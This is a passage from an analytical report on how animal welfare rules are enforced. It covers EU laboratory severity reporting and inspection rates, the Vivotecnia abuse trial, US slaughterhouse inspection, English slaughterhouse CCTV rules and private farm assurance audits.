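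Comparisons between countries are harder still. Finnish laboratories recorded 2,196 severe uses out of 69,119 in 2023, according to the Finnish Food Authority (2025). That rate of 3.2 percent is about a third of the overall rate. Finnish researchers may treat animals more gently, classify severity more leniently or do different experiments.

The European Commission advises against such comparisons for the last of these reasons. For example, almost all EU production of antibodies in the abdomens of live mice takes place in France, and 95 percent of those mice suffer severely. A fairer comparison would match species and purpose, such as mice in cancer research in two countries. Anyone can now attempt this, since the Commission made its full database downloadable in May 2025. Even then, a difference in reported severity could come from either the experiments or how they were scored.

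### Looking back at whole projects

In a retrospective assessment, the competent authority reviews a finished project to determine whether it met its aims, how much harm it did, and how similar work could use fewer animals or hurt them less. The assessment covers the whole project, whereas actual severity describes each use of an animal.

Around 30 percent of the projects that authorities approved between 2018 and 2022 were due for a retrospective assessment, according to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024). The directive required two-thirds of these assessments, mostly because the project included severe procedures and sometimes because it used primates. Evaluators chose to require the rest.

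These reviews can show whether the predicted benefits arrived, which annual returns do not. They are weaker as a check on suffering, because the authority works from documents that the laboratory supplies. The choice of projects to review also depends on how much suffering researchers predict. If they expect moderate suffering and the animals suffer severely, the project may escape review unless an evaluator selected it at the start.

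### How to check the reports

The most direct test is blind re-scoring. A second assessor examines the same animals without knowing the first assessor's scores or which animals received the treatment. The result needs a correction for luck, because most animals fall into two classes. Two people who assigned classes at random in the 2023 proportions would agree on 41 percent of animals. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

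kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors agree on 70 percent of animals, kappa is (0.70 − 0.41) ÷ 0.59, or about 0.49, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Inspectors could check a laboratory's reporting by picking animals at random from its yearly return and comparing each one's reported severity class with the score sheets, weights and drug logs. They should pay particular attention to uses reported as moderate, because if 5 percent of the 2.9 million moderate uses in 2023 were really severe, the true number of severe uses would be 21 percent higher than the published one. A random sample of 1,000 such records would be enough to detect an error of that size, if the laboratories had written down what happened.

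A video camera in the cage of mouse 17 would have kept recording over the weekend, and outside assessors could have scored the footage without knowing what the researcher had written. Footage does not show everything, so the assessors would also need physical measurements. *Assessing the severity of laparotomy and partial hepatectomy in male rats* recommends combining behaviour with clinical signs and biochemical markers. Doing this for eight million uses a year would be far too expensive, but regulators could do it for a few hundred randomly chosen animals and publish how often laboratories had rated severity too low.

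## Why does one EU directive yield such different inspection from country to country?

In 2022 Austria reported 80 inspections of animal research sites and Croatia reported three, although Croatia had more laboratories. Both countries apply Directive 2010/63, which sets a minimum number of visits but lets each government decide how many visits are unannounced, how many inspectors to employ and how heavily to punish a breach. Three countries missed even the minimum in every year from 2018 to 2022.

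### What the directive fixes and what it leaves open

Article 34 of the European Union's directive requires authorities to visit at least a third of "users" (establishments that carry out experiments) and every site with primates each year. To decide which other sites need frequent visits, authorities consider the number and species of animals, the number and types of projects, the site's record and any other sign of trouble. They must keep inspection records for at least five years.

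A country that inspects 20 of its 90 users has clearly broken the one-third rule. It is less clear whether a country that announces 95 percent of its visits has broken the directive, which requires only that an "appropriate proportion" be unannounced. Article 60 is just as vague, requiring penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive without setting an amount.

The European Commission must consider the share of unannounced visits when it decides whether to examine a national inspectorate under Article 35.

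### What governments reported for 2018–2022

The best figures come from the European Commission's 2024 overview, which covers the 27 EU members and Norway. Governments filled in a questionnaire about their own performance, so the Commission depends on national authorities for its information, much as those authorities depend on laboratories.

Inspections fell from 2,354 in 2018 to 2,235 in 2022, and unannounced inspections fell from 919 to 778. The Netherlands alone made 143 fewer inspections, more than the net fall of 119. It made 225 in 2018, more than two for every user, and 82 in 2022.

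In the table below, the last two columns combine the Commission's figures for all five years.

| Country | Inspecting authorities | Users, 2022 | Inspections, 2022 | Inspections per 100 users, 2022 | Unannounced share, 2018–22 | Years below one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 10 | 57 | 80 | 140 | 93% | 0 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 77 | 82 | 106 | 25% | 0 |
| Poland | 315 | 142 | 118 | 83 | 36% | 0 |
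| Germany | 245 | 965 | 734 | 76 | 39% | 0 |
| Portugal | 1 | 50 | 12 | 24 | 0% | 5 |
| Greece | 88 | 62 | 6 | 10 | 9% | 5 |
| Croatia | 1 | 67 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 5 |

Latvia did little better than the bottom three. It made four inspections in 2018 and none in the next four years. Nine other countries fell below one inspection for every three users in at least one year.

A country with a ratio below a third missed the minimum, but one with a higher ratio may have missed it too, because the inspection totals include repeat visits to the same site and visits to breeders and suppliers that do no experiments. Germany has 469 such breeders and suppliers. If its 734 inspections were spread over all 1,434 sites, the rate would be 51 per 100 instead of 76. When the Commission asked governments, 18 admitted that they had missed a minimum requirement for inspection, five more than the ratios show. Some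 may have been thinking of unannounced visits, but the gap suggests that the ratios make several countries look more compliant than they were.

Countries also count users differently. Belgium often authorises several departments of one university separately, while another country might authorise the whole university as one user. Three inspections in Belgium may therefore cover no more of a university than one inspection elsewhere.

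Croatia told the Commission that it inspects annually regardless of risk, but also that it made between three and ten inspections a year. These answers are hard to reconcile, though perhaps it returns to the same few sites each time. The duty to carry out annual inspections of sites that keep primates is even harder to check, because the Commission's totals do not separate visits to those 108 sites.

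### Visits without warning

Eight countries made no unannounced inspections in 2022. Cyprus, Latvia and Malta made no inspections at all that year, while Estonia, Greece, Croatia, Norway and Portugal announced every visit. The Commission's text lists Estonia, Croatia and Cyprus as making no unannounced visits in all five years, but its table shows that Portugal and Latvia made none either.

In some years between 2013 and 2017, all inspections in Croatia, Estonia and Lithuania were unannounced, according to Research Professional News. Lithuania has mostly continued this practice, but Croatia and Estonia made no unannounced visits from 2018 to 2022. A reported zero can also reflect missing data. Poland reported no unannounced visits for 2013 to 2017, but its government later explained that the veterinary inspectorate had not supplied the figures for the last two of those years.

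Inspectors may find fewer infringements when they announce their visits. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Croatia, Hungary, Latvia, Malta and Portugal told the Commission that they had seen no infringements in five years. Of their 320 inspections, 13 (4 percent) were unannounced, compared with 36 percent in the other 20 countries, all of which reported infringements.

Part of this pattern arises because most of the eight countries are small and made few inspections of any kind, so they had fewer chances to find anything. Hungary and Portugal also reported written orders for improvement, which suggests that they found faults but did not call them infringements. Estonia announced all 42 of its visits and still found poor records and bad hygiene. But Hungary made 119 inspections and Bulgaria 79, and it is hard to believe that every laboratory they visited was following every rule. More likely, their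 inspectors saw sites at their best, looked less closely or recorded less.

### Testing the explanations

Vague wording explains much of the variation in surprise visits. The directive requires an "appropriate proportion" of inspections to be unannounced, and governments chose anything from none to more than nine in ten. Vague wording does not explain why Croatia, Greece and Portugal missed the one-third minimum, because the directive states that minimum as a number.

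The meaning of "user" causes some confusion about that number. Sweden told the Commission that its regional boards had disagreed about how to apply the terms "establishment" and "user", and so about how many inspections each had to carry out. Sweden made only 16 inspections per 100 users in 2020. It has since updated its checklists and developed a national system for choosing sites by risk, and it met the one-third ratio in 2021 and 2022.

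Some governments have argued that surprise visits are impractical. After the Commission published its first report in February 2020, the Czech agriculture ministry told Research Professional News that they were "not possible", because laboratories need strict hygiene and a representative of the site must be present. But the country's own later figures show 28 unannounced visits in 2018 and ten in 2019. Poland gave similar reasons for its low number of unannounced visits, including work with infectious agents. Inspectors can wear protective clothing or wait for the right member of staff, and perhaps a few high-security laboratories could be exempt. These difficulties cannot justify announcing every visit, since Austria announces only 7 percent of its visits.

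Greece, Croatia, Cyprus and Portugal blamed a shortage of inspectors. In Croatia and Sweden the same inspectors also check on animals outside research. The shortage is probably real, but fixing it would not take many people. Based on their numbers of users in 2022, Croatia needed at least 23 inspections, Greece 21 and Portugal 17. Together they made 21, which is 40 too few. One American inspector makes about 127 visits a year, on the estimate given earlier. Even if a European laboratory takes three times as long to inspect, the missing visits would be roughly one inspector's work, which could be divided into a part-time post in each country. The three governments have left this small gap open for five years, so they have evidently given it low priority.

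The number of authorities is a weaker explanation for low coverage. The 28 countries have 1,088 inspecting authorities between them, which made an average of about two inspections each in 2022. Croatia and Portugal have one authority each and still missed the minimum, while Poland, with 315, passed it comfortably. Having many authorities is more likely to harm the quality of inspections. Poland carried out 118 inspections that year, so at least 197 of its authorities made none, and neither did at least 82 of the 88 in Greece. An official who sees a laboratory once every few years will struggle to judge whether a mouse needs more pain relief. Some governments raised this problem, and the Commission warns that authorities with little work get few chances to build up expertise.

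Training does not remove these differences. Only Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg and Latvia told the Commission that their inspectors have to take the EU's course for inspectors, and Latvia's inspectors made no visits after 2018. Several other countries have their own training, and most use a checklist. Greece has a checklist, but not all of its inspectors use it yet.

The pandemic clearly reduced inspections for a time. In 2020, when many laboratories kept out visitors, inspections fell to 1,905 and unannounced ones to 564. But both numbers had already dropped in 2019, and Croatia, Greece and Portugal were below the minimum before the pandemic began. By 2022, inspections overall had recovered more fully than unannounced ones.

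Another explanation is that governments have faced little risk of Commission action over poor inspection. The legal cases described in the overview concern whether each country has copied the directive properly into national law, and by 2019 the Commission had settled this with eight countries, including Greece, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta. A government can therefore pass the Commission's legal check while hardly inspecting. The overview also lists the Commission's meetings, guidance documents, databases and training courses, but no examination of a national inspectorate under Article 35.

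### Penalties and publication

Twenty countries reported infringements. The most common was poor record-keeping, found in 17 countries. Eleven had found sites that could not show they checked their animals daily, nine had found experiments that used more animals than permitted, and six had found failures to relieve pain or discomfort.

Authorities usually responded with a written order to fix the problem by a deadline. Seven countries had stopped projects, eight had imposed fines through legal action and four had brought prosecutions. The Commission did not require governments to report the number or size of their fines, so nobody can calculate an average EU fine to compare with the American ones.

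Five governments did report their maximum fine:

| Country | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Czechia | €40,000 |
| Germany | €25,000 |
| Poland | €11,000 |
| Slovakia | €3,500 |
| Italy | €150 |

The Italian figure is so low that it may be missing three zeros. If it is, Italy has the highest maximum of the five. The Commission describes the range as about tenfold, which is right only if we leave out Italy. Even Slovakia's €3,500 would be a small expense for a drug company, though perhaps not for a university department.

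Losing authorisation would hurt an establishment more than most of these fines, but it very rarely happens. Governments reported withdrawing or suspending the authorisations of 61 establishments in five years. Italy accounted for 44, almost all at the institution's own request. Excluding such cases, the Commission estimated that about 11 were for breaking the rules, out of more than 4,000 establishments.

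Authorities also withdrew 57 project authorisations. Germany withdrew 29 and the Netherlands 17, but some of the Dutch withdrawals involved no fault because a new authorisation had replaced the old one. The nine countries that withdrew any authorisations had approved 6,861 projects in 2022 alone.

The public can rarely check how authorities reach these decisions. Nine of the 22 governments that answered a voluntary question about publication said they publish some information about inspection or enforcement. Czechia and Ireland publish only a summary. Germany and Italy, which carried out 42 percent of all inspections in 2022, publish nothing. The US regulator, APHIS, posts its inspection reports online.

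### Has inspection improved?

The Commission reports progress in several areas. Governments sent better data than they had for the first report, and by April 2024 the Commission had closed its legal cases with 23 countries. Sixteen governments said that inspection had reduced the risks at laboratories, and 14 said that noncompliance had declined.

The last two claims deserve little weight. Latvia made both after four inspections in five years, and Croatia claimed lower risk after 26. Fewer recorded faults also don't necessarily mean better care. Sweden told the Commission that better inspections may increase the number of reported deficiencies.

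The inspection figures got slightly worse between the two reports. The earlier figures come from the European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2020), which summarises the Commission's first report, and the later ones come from the overview's tables.

| | 2013–17 | 2018–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries at or above one-third every year | 18 | 15 |
| Countries below one-third in some years | 9 | 10 |
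| Countries below one-third every year | 1 | 3 |
| Countries with no unannounced visits | 5 | 5 |
| Share of visits unannounced | about 40% | 35% |

The comparison is rough, because Britain appears only in the earlier period and Norway only in the later one, which includes the pandemic. Changes in how countries count users also affect it. The government of Hungary, the country that missed the minimum throughout the earlier period, argued that the rule should cover only establishments that perform experiments, not all those with permission to. In 2018 Hungary reported more than two inspections per user. It may have inspected more, counted fewer users, or both.

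Governments must next report in November 2028. The Commission could ask them how many different users inspectors visited, and use that number instead of the misleading ratio to test the one-third rule directly. Setting a minimum share of unannounced visits would require changing the directive, but the Commission would then have a clear breach to act on when a country fell below the minimum.

### Vivotecnia

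In April 2021 the campaign group Cruelty Free International released covert footage from Vivotecnia, a Madrid company that tests products on animals for drug and biotechnology firms. A worker using the name Carlota Saorsa had filmed there for about 18 months. According to the complaint that followed, the footage showed staff abusing and humiliating dogs, rabbits, monkeys and other animals. Even the European Animal Research Association, which speaks for the research sector, condemned clear failures in training, practices and management.

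Madrid's regional government stepped in quickly. EARA's *Vivotecnia update* describes a temporary closure pending an investigation. But Cruelty Free International's *Vivotecnia Update* reports that the suspension applied only to new projects, so existing experiments could continue, and that the region lifted it later in 2021.

Two Vivotecnia employees, a laboratory technician and an animal caretaker, stood trial for animal abuse on 7 and 8 May 2026. Prosecutors sought prison sentences of a year for one and 11 months for the other. The court acquitted both, according to Europa Press's *Absueltos dos técnicos del laboratoio Vivotecnia acusados de maltrato animal* (2026).

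One of the men had helped to kill a rabbit without properly checking that it was sedated and held securely. The rabbit jumped off the table. The judge found no proof that the fall had killed or seriously injured it, that the man was in charge of the procedure, or that he knew the sedation had failed.

The case against his colleague was stronger. The judge found that the colleague had drawn blood from behind the eyes of several rats without adequate anaesthesia, against the study's protocol, and had caused them unnecessary pain. But the criminal law in force in 2019 required proof of death or serious injury. Drawing blood this way injures a rat even when the technician follows the rules, and the judge could not be sure that the inadequate anaesthesia had made the injuries worse. The conduct might have been a minor offence of cruelty, but nobody had filed a complaint within the one-year time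 limit.

Cruelty Free International is appealing against the acquittal over the rats but not the one over the rabbit. It argues that doing a painful test without the required anaesthetic should itself count as serious injury. The animal-rights party PACMA has appealed over both, according to Qué!'s *PACMA recurre la absolución de Vivotecnia* (2026). The campaigners have a good moral argument, since anaesthetic is meant to prevent pain. The judge's reading is still understandable, because criminal courts should not stretch the word "injury" to cover pain that leaves no trace. But a regulator should be able to fine a laboratory for breaking the anaesthesia rule without proving lasting harm.

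The company was never tried. Cristina García, a lawyer and PACMA's vice-president, explains in El Español's *Cristina García, jurista* (2026) that the criminal code of the time did not allow companies to be charged with this offence. She adds that no senior manager was tried and that, of a great many recordings, only the incidents with the rabbit and the rats reached court.

Neither the campaigners nor Europa Press reports what official inspectors had found at Vivotecnia before the footage came out, so it is unclear whether inspectors overlooked the abuse, failed to act on it or were not there to see it. In 2019, when the incidents with the rats took place, Spain made 20 unannounced inspections for about 250 users, so a typical laboratory had at most an 8 percent chance of a surprise visit.

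Covert filming was a poor substitute for inspection here, even though the court accepted the footage as evidence. If an investigator films for 18 months before going public, the time limit on some minor offences will run out before anyone can report them, whereas an inspector who saw the same procedure could have reported it that day.

In November 2026 the Spanish government awarded Vivotecnia an 18-month, €582,975 contract to run two of the national research council's animal facilities, according to Redacción Médica's *El Gobierno adjudica a Vivotecnia el mantenimiento de dos de los animalarios* (2026).

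## Do resident inspectors and cameras enforce slaughter rules?

A slaughterhouse usually has an official on site whenever it operates, while a laboratory can go a year or more without an inspection. English slaughterhouses must also film every area that holds live animals. Officials therefore see far more than laboratory inspectors do, and cameras have given them useful evidence. But officials watch very little of the footage, and in some of the worst cases they already knew of violations and failed to stop them.

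### What American inspectors can do

Under the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act, workers must stun livestock before shackling, hoisting or cutting them, except in religious slaughter. They use gas, electricity, a gunshot or a captive bolt gun, which strikes the forehead. The stun must work on the first attempt. The rules also cover the hours before slaughter, requiring, for example, that animals in holding pens have water and that workers drive them no faster than a normal walk.

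USDA does not protect poultry, which are most of the animals that Americans eat. British law does, and birds made up 98 percent of the animals killed in England and Wales in 2025–26, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Analysis of Trends for Major and Critical Animal Welfare Law Breaches* (2026).

GAO's *Humane Methods of Slaughter Act* (2010) describes what the meat inspectors from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) can do about cruelty:

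- Write a noncompliance report, including what the plant must correct.
- Put a "reject tag" on a piece of equipment or an area, which the plant then cannot use until the inspector is satisfied. A tag on the only stunning box stops the line.
- Suspend the whole plant if the violation is "egregious", such as skinning a conscious animal. The chief inspector on site can do this at once, and district officials then make the final decision.
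- Withdraw inspection altogether. The plant cannot sell meat across state lines without inspectors, and has to apply again to get them back.

A suspended slaughter plant starts losing money within the hour, whereas APHIS took almost a year on average to act against a laboratory or kennel, even after speeding up.

### How inspectors used these powers

In mid-2009 GAO surveyed the chief inspectors at a random sample of American slaughter plants, and 235 replied. GAO described several violations and asked what action inspectors should take on each.

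| Violation | Suspend plant | Tag equipment or area | Report only | Nothing, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric prods used on most animals | 9% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Several failed shots with a bolt gun | 23% | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| Several misplaced electrical stuns | 17% | 37% | 34% | 11% |
| Animals driven on top of each other | 40% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| No water over a weekend | 55% | 36% | 9% | 2% |

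FSIS guidance called for both a report and a tag whenever a violation was injuring animals or involved inhumane treatment. More than a third of inspectors would have done less than that after several failed shots. The guidance let inspectors suspend a plant for an egregious violation but never required it, so some of the disagreement among inspectors came from the guidance itself.

Inspectors' survey answers may not match what they do, but GAO found similar inconsistency in their reports. In 2009 a worker in the Raleigh district shot a bull twice with a bolt gun without knocking it out, then pushed a knife-sharpening steel into the hole in its skull. The inspector called this egregious but only tagged the stunning box.

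Enforcement also varied by district and plant size. Between 2005 and 2007, ten of the 15 FSIS districts suspended 35 plants. The other five districts oversaw 56 percent of the animals and suspended none. Inspectors at large plants were more willing to suspend than those at very small ones. For misplaced electrical stuns, 32 percent of inspectors at large plants would have done so, compared with 15 percent at very small plants.

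Some inspectors also lacked basic knowledge. More than half of the inspectors gave a wrong answer about at least one of six possible signs that an animal is still conscious, and 18 percent did not recognise rhythmic breathing as a sign of consciousness.

Workers could also see inspectors coming, since even an inspector who is in the building all day is absent from most of its rooms at any given time. At large plants, 39 percent of chief inspectors said staff handled animals better when an inspector arrived, and a quarter said staff often or always warned each other, for instance by radio or whistle.

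FSIS officials said that inspectors should generally spend 20 percent of their time on humane handling and other work besides food safety. But humane handling took only about 1 percent of the inspection budget, according to *Humane Methods of Slaughter Act*, GAO testimony to Congress (Shames 2010). Among six pig plants of similar size, the time inspectors spent on humane handling ranged from 1.8 to 9.7 hours per shift.

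### Two plants with inspectors on site

In February 2008, covert video showed workers at the Westland/Hallmark plant in California shocking cows that could not stand, spraying them with high-pressure hoses and ramming them with a forklift. Inspectors had written no humane-handling reports there since December 2004. FSIS staff acknowledged at least two earlier incidents of abuse, but the inspectors had only told workers to stop, believing they did not need to report a problem that the plant fixed immediately.

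Nationally, suspensions rose from 12 in 2007 to 97 in 2008, and worse treatment of animals surely can't explain the whole increase. FSIS had told inspectors to spend 50 to 100 percent more time on humane handling from March to May, and it found that they wrote more noncompliance reports when they spent more time on it.

At Bushway Packing in Vermont, inspectors did record abuse. FSIS suspended the plant in May, June and July 2009, twice for dragging conscious week-old calves and once after a worker threw a calf from the upper deck of a truck. The plant reopened each time. In October USDA received a video of workers there skinning and beheading conscious calves. GAO noted that FSIS had never told its districts how many suspensions should lead them to seek to withdraw inspection from a plant.

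These findings are from 2009 and earlier, so they are better evidence of how resident inspection can fail than of how well FSIS inspects now.

### The British and Spanish camera rules

Cameras could in principle show what happens when the inspector is in another room. England has required them in slaughterhouses since November 2018, wherever live animals are unloaded, kept, handled, stunned or killed. Operators must keep the recordings for 90 days and let officials see them. Scotland made its own regulations in 2020, which the Welsh Government (2022) cited when it consulted on similar rules. The Welsh rules took effect in June 2024, and all 19 slaughterhouses in Wales complied by the end of January 2025, according to *Animal Welfare Report 2024/25* (Wynn-Davies and Maher, 2025). Spain also adopted a camera requirement, by royal decree, in 2022.

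Many English plants had cameras before the 2018 rules required them, because supermarkets or farm assurance schemes wanted them. Defra's *The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* (2023), the farming ministry's official review of the English rules, reports that about 50 percent of red meat plants and 70 percent of poultry plants in England and Wales had cameras in 2016. These were mostly the larger plants, so 99 percent of poultry and 91 percent of cattle were killed in a plant with some cameras. But only 37 percent of the plants with cameras filmed the stunning area, and almost a fifth would not give official veterinarians unrestricted access to the footage. Before 2018, a veterinarian could seize a recording only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which were hard to establish without seeing the recording.

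The Food Standards Agency (FSA) enforces slaughter law in England and Wales through veterinarians in the plants. Its staff must watch at least 15 minutes of CCTV footage every working day, some live and some recorded. If a plant runs ten cameras for eight hours, 15 minutes is 0.3 percent of what they record. Compassion in World Farming's *Review of The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses*, the campaign group's response to Defra, argues that the benefits of cameras depend on how much of the footage people watch.

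### Did cameras improve conduct?

Defra concluded that the camera rules had improved welfare. Its main statistical evidence was a 30 percent fall in serious breaches between 2019–20 and 2020–21. But 98 of the first year's breaches were about introducing the new camera rules and some technical requirements, and without them the fall was 11 percent.

The second year was also the first year of the pandemic, when social distancing made it harder for officials to watch animals in person. Defra interpreted the figures for this period inconsistently. It cited a fall in breaches as a sign that cameras deter abuse, but also cited the lack of any significant change as proof that monitoring had stayed effective.

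The Food Standards Agency's longer series provides little evidence of a lasting deterrent. It counts breaches that harmed animals or put their welfare at risk in slaughterhouses in England and Wales.

| Year (April to March) | Breaches | Animals affected per million killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 382 | – |
| 2019–20 | 480 | – |
| 2020–21 | 338 | – |
| 2021–22 | 372 | 49.4 |
| 2022–23 | 354 | 49.2 |
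| 2023–24 | 362 | 43.7 |
| 2024–25 | 509 | 32.8 |
| 2025–26 | 542 | 32.5 |

The first row includes five months of compulsory cameras, so the series has no full year from before cameras were required. Recorded breaches stayed fairly flat, apart from the 2019–20 peak, until they rose by half in the last two years. The rise could be because workers behaved worse or because officials noticed and recorded more.

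If cameras had improved detection, officials should have found many of the extra breaches on video. The FSA's summary attributes 103 breaches to cameras in 2025–26, or 19 percent of the total, but its own breakdown contradicts this:

| Type of breach | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials saw it or someone reported it | 391 | 439 |
| Officials found it on video | 52 | 34 |
| The plant broke the camera rules | 35 | 47 |
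| The plant lacked a required written procedure | 31 | 22 |
| **Total** | **509** | **542** |

The summary's figure of 103 is the sum of the last three rows. Officials found only 34 breaches, or 6 percent, on video. That number fell while the total rose, so better detection by camera cannot explain the latest increase.

Some of the increase in recorded breaches probably reflects worse conduct, though it is unclear from the figures how much. The share of breaches in the more serious category rose from 47 to 51 percent in 2024–25 and stayed there, whereas it should have fallen if officials had mainly started writing up smaller problems. One plant in the English Midlands also accounted for 42 of the breaches in 2024–25. Officials may still have become better at recording what they saw in person, since the FSA issued new guidance on recording welfare cases that year.

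The fall in affected animals is weak evidence of improvement, because 98 percent of those animals in 2025–26 were birds, from only 78 incidents, so a few large accidents can decide whether the rate rises or falls. The rates for individual species are even less reliable. The FSA lists 8.5 million cattle and 1.8 million pigs, while Defra's 2016 figures imply about 2.2 million cattle and 8.3 million pigs, so the FSA has apparently swapped the two. With the swap corrected, the rate for cattle is about 54 per million instead of 12, the highest of any species.

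All these rates are probably far too low. Officials recorded serious breaches affecting 613 cattle, sheep and pigs in 2025–26, or 28 per million. Temple Grandin, an expert on livestock handling, designed the American meat industry's scoring system, which lets a large plant pass if up to five animals in 100 need a second stun, or 50,000 per million. British plants may do much better than this limit, and officials may not record a failed stun that a worker corrects at once, but it is hard to believe that either explains a gap of nearly 1,800 times.

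Before cameras were compulsory, the FSA arranged unannounced inspections of every slaughterhouse in Britain and rated 87 percent of them good, according to Pig World's *FSA to consider new consumer research on animal welfare issues*. Repeating those inspections with the same criteria and comparing the ratings could provide a better test. The FSA could also publish separate figures for Wales, which introduced cameras almost six years after England, and see whether Welsh plants changed relative to English ones.

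### What cameras do well

The case for using cameras to prove breaches is stronger. In Britain, each worker who handles or kills animals needs a personal slaughter licence. The FSA suspended or revoked 39 of these licences in 2020–21, and used video in 13 of those cases. Between 2019 and 2022 it used recordings as evidence in 117 enforcement cases, at least one of which led to a conviction. Video has also cleared some workers of false accusations, and some plants use it for training.

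Cameras can also show animals behaving more naturally. Sheep tend to hide lameness when a person is watching, so a veterinarian may notice a limp on video that she would miss in the pen.

Routine viewing finds much less. If about 250 plants each operate 250 days a year, watching 15 minutes of footage a day at each takes about 15,600 hours a year, or some 460 hours for every breach that officials found on video in 2025–26. Small plants open on fewer days, so the true number of hours per breach is probably lower. Even so, watching a small, unselected part of the footage seems an inefficient way to find abuse.

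### T&S Abattoir

In July and August 2024 an activist secretly filmed at a West Midlands slaughterhouse that had compulsory cameras and an official veterinarian. The BBC's *Abattoir licence revoked over welfare breaches* names the plant as T&S Abattoir in Arley, Warwickshire. The footage became public in February 2025, and in May the FSA revoked the plant's approval to operate.

The main failure came after officials had found breaches at the plant. According to Wynn-Davies and Maher, the FSA recorded 42 there in 2024–25, about one in 12 of all the breaches it found in England and Wales. Before the footage came out, it had taken enforcement action, increased its presence at the plant and investigated a case for prosecution. Officials may have missed some of the abuse that the activist filmed, but they knew that the plant kept breaking the rules, and it stayed open for about nine months after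 the filming.

Enforcement was weakest at punishing breaches and getting them fixed. The FSA says it revoked the approval because the operator had failed to fix repeated breaches, a step it very rarely takes. *Slaughterhouses* (Dalton, 2025), a health minister's answer to Parliament, reports that the agency suspended one slaughterhouse's approval over welfare in 2020 and withdrew two approvals in 2025, partly over welfare. An internal audit that sampled seven plants later judged the approval process robust, but the agency was assessing its own work.

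The company's own supervision failed as well. The owner told The Independent that it dismissed three workers as soon as it saw the activist's footage. The law required the company to film wherever there were live animals, so a manager who checked the recordings could probably have seen the same conduct months earlier. By February the 90-day retention period had passed, so the company could legally have deleted its recordings from the previous summer.

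T&S killed animals without stunning them, but the FSA's analysis found no clear evidence that breaches are more or less common in this kind of slaughter.

Detection may have been the bigger problem at other plants. The campaign group Animal Justice Project says it filmed daily lawbreaking at a Chester abattoir that had both cameras and a government veterinarian, according to Surge's *Lawbreaking and abuse rife at slaughterhouse despite CCTV and vet presence*. In February 2026 someone secretly filmed kosher cattle slaughter at another plant. The Food Standards Agency removed or suspended some workers after it learned of the footage and is still investigating, according to its *Annual Animal Welfare Report 2025/26* (2026). The agency also examined covert footage from December 2025 and found no violation inside the slaughterhouse.

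### Should software review the footage?

By 2010, American slaughter plants could hire companies to watch their cameras remotely, score how workers handled animals and send managers regular feedback. Software could review far more footage in a similar way. Defra wrote in 2023 that work on this seemed to be at an early stage and that the department was following the research.

Software would be most useful for common, visible faults. Suppose a plant stuns 1,000 cattle in a 40-hour week and the first stun fails on 20 of them. If officials spent all of their 15 minutes a day watching the stunning camera, they would see about 31 stuns a week and, on average, fewer than one failure. Software that flagged 90 percent of the failures, and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the good stuns, would send them about 38 clips a week, 18 of them real failures. At half a minute per clip, checking them all would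 take about 20 minutes.

Deliberate cruelty is rarer, so it is harder to find this way. If a worker beat one animal in 10,000, the same error rate would produce 200 false alarms for each beating. Checking them would still be manageable, taking less than two hours, but the software might miss the beating if the worker's back blocked the camera or if its training data included few similar examples. The FSA says that cameras do not replace direct observation by officials, and software should not replace it either.

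Cameras have cost more than expected, but the cost per animal is small. Defra first estimated the cost of the English rules at £2.6 million over ten years and later raised this to £9.7 million, because cameras wore out in about five years and reviewing footage took paid staff time. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of a penny per animal. Small abattoirs have more reason to complain, since a new system costs each of them about £6,500 and they spread that cost over far fewer animals. If the government also required software, it could reasonably pay for it at the smallest sites.

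Privacy is a more serious objection. Workers now know that an official might watch a few minutes of their day, but software would monitor all of it. Managers could also use it to measure speed or punish workers for talking. The law could limit this by confining the software to areas with live animals, barring its use for tracking productivity, and requiring unflagged footage to be deleted on schedule. Workers have a weaker claim to privacy while stunning animals than in a break room, but they still need protection from employers who want to use the recordings for other purposes.

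The hardest problem is that operators control the cameras and recordings. The FSA told Defra that plants had lost footage many times after officials asked for it. In 2025–26 a court fined two partners in a red meat plant £800 each for failing to keep 90 days of recordings. A year earlier, a court had fined another operator £6,000 for excessive stunning of cattle. An operator can therefore be fined less for losing a recording than for the offence it would have proved. A court fined one operator £46,800 for deliberate obstruction, but to prove obstruction when footage is lost, prosecutors would have to show that the loss was not an accident.

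Software that the plant controls would have the same weakness, because a manager could set it to send fewer alerts. The footage should go straight to storage that the FSA controls, and the FSA should set the alert threshold. It could test the software by having veterinarians score a random sample of footage without seeing the alerts, and publish how many breaches the software missed.

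## Do private farm assurance audits find poor welfare?

Private audits find many faults in housing and upkeep, and certified farms in Britain break welfare law less often than other farms. It is much less clear how often auditors find serious suffering. Campaigners have repeatedly filmed such suffering on certified farms, and no scheme appears to have measured how much of it the audits miss.

### How a scheme works

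RSPCA Assured is a useful example because it covers only animal welfare, whereas larger schemes such as Red Tractor also cover food safety. The RSPCA, an animal charity, started it in 1994 as Freedom Food. It has about 4,000 members, mostly farms but also hauliers, hatcheries and slaughterhouses.

Before a farm can use the label, it must meet the RSPCA's standards, which average more than 500 per species. The scheme then audits the farm at least once a year. Farmers normally know the date, because the auditor has to go through a lot of records with them. If the auditor finds that a farm isn't meeting a standard, the farm gets a deadline to fix the problem.

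RSPCA Assured's *Reviews and sanctions* lists heavier penalties for worse cases, including formal warnings, extra unannounced audits at the farm's expense, and temporary or permanent loss of membership. The scheme may also pass evidence of cruelty to the authorities, but it does not promise to. Under Red Tractor's *Our risk based approach to assessments*, a suspended farm cannot sell anything as assured. After the farm corrects its faults and rejoins, an auditor returns unannounced, and the farm loses its membership if it has not improved.

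The accounts of RSPCA Assured (2024) show £4.9 million in licence fees for the label, £1.4 million in membership fees and £6.4 million in spending. Membership fees come to only about £350 per member, and most of the scheme's income depends on companies using its label. RSPCA Assured also aims to expand from about 13 percent of the livestock market to 50 percent, according to The Grocer. Expelling farms therefore works against both its income and its growth.

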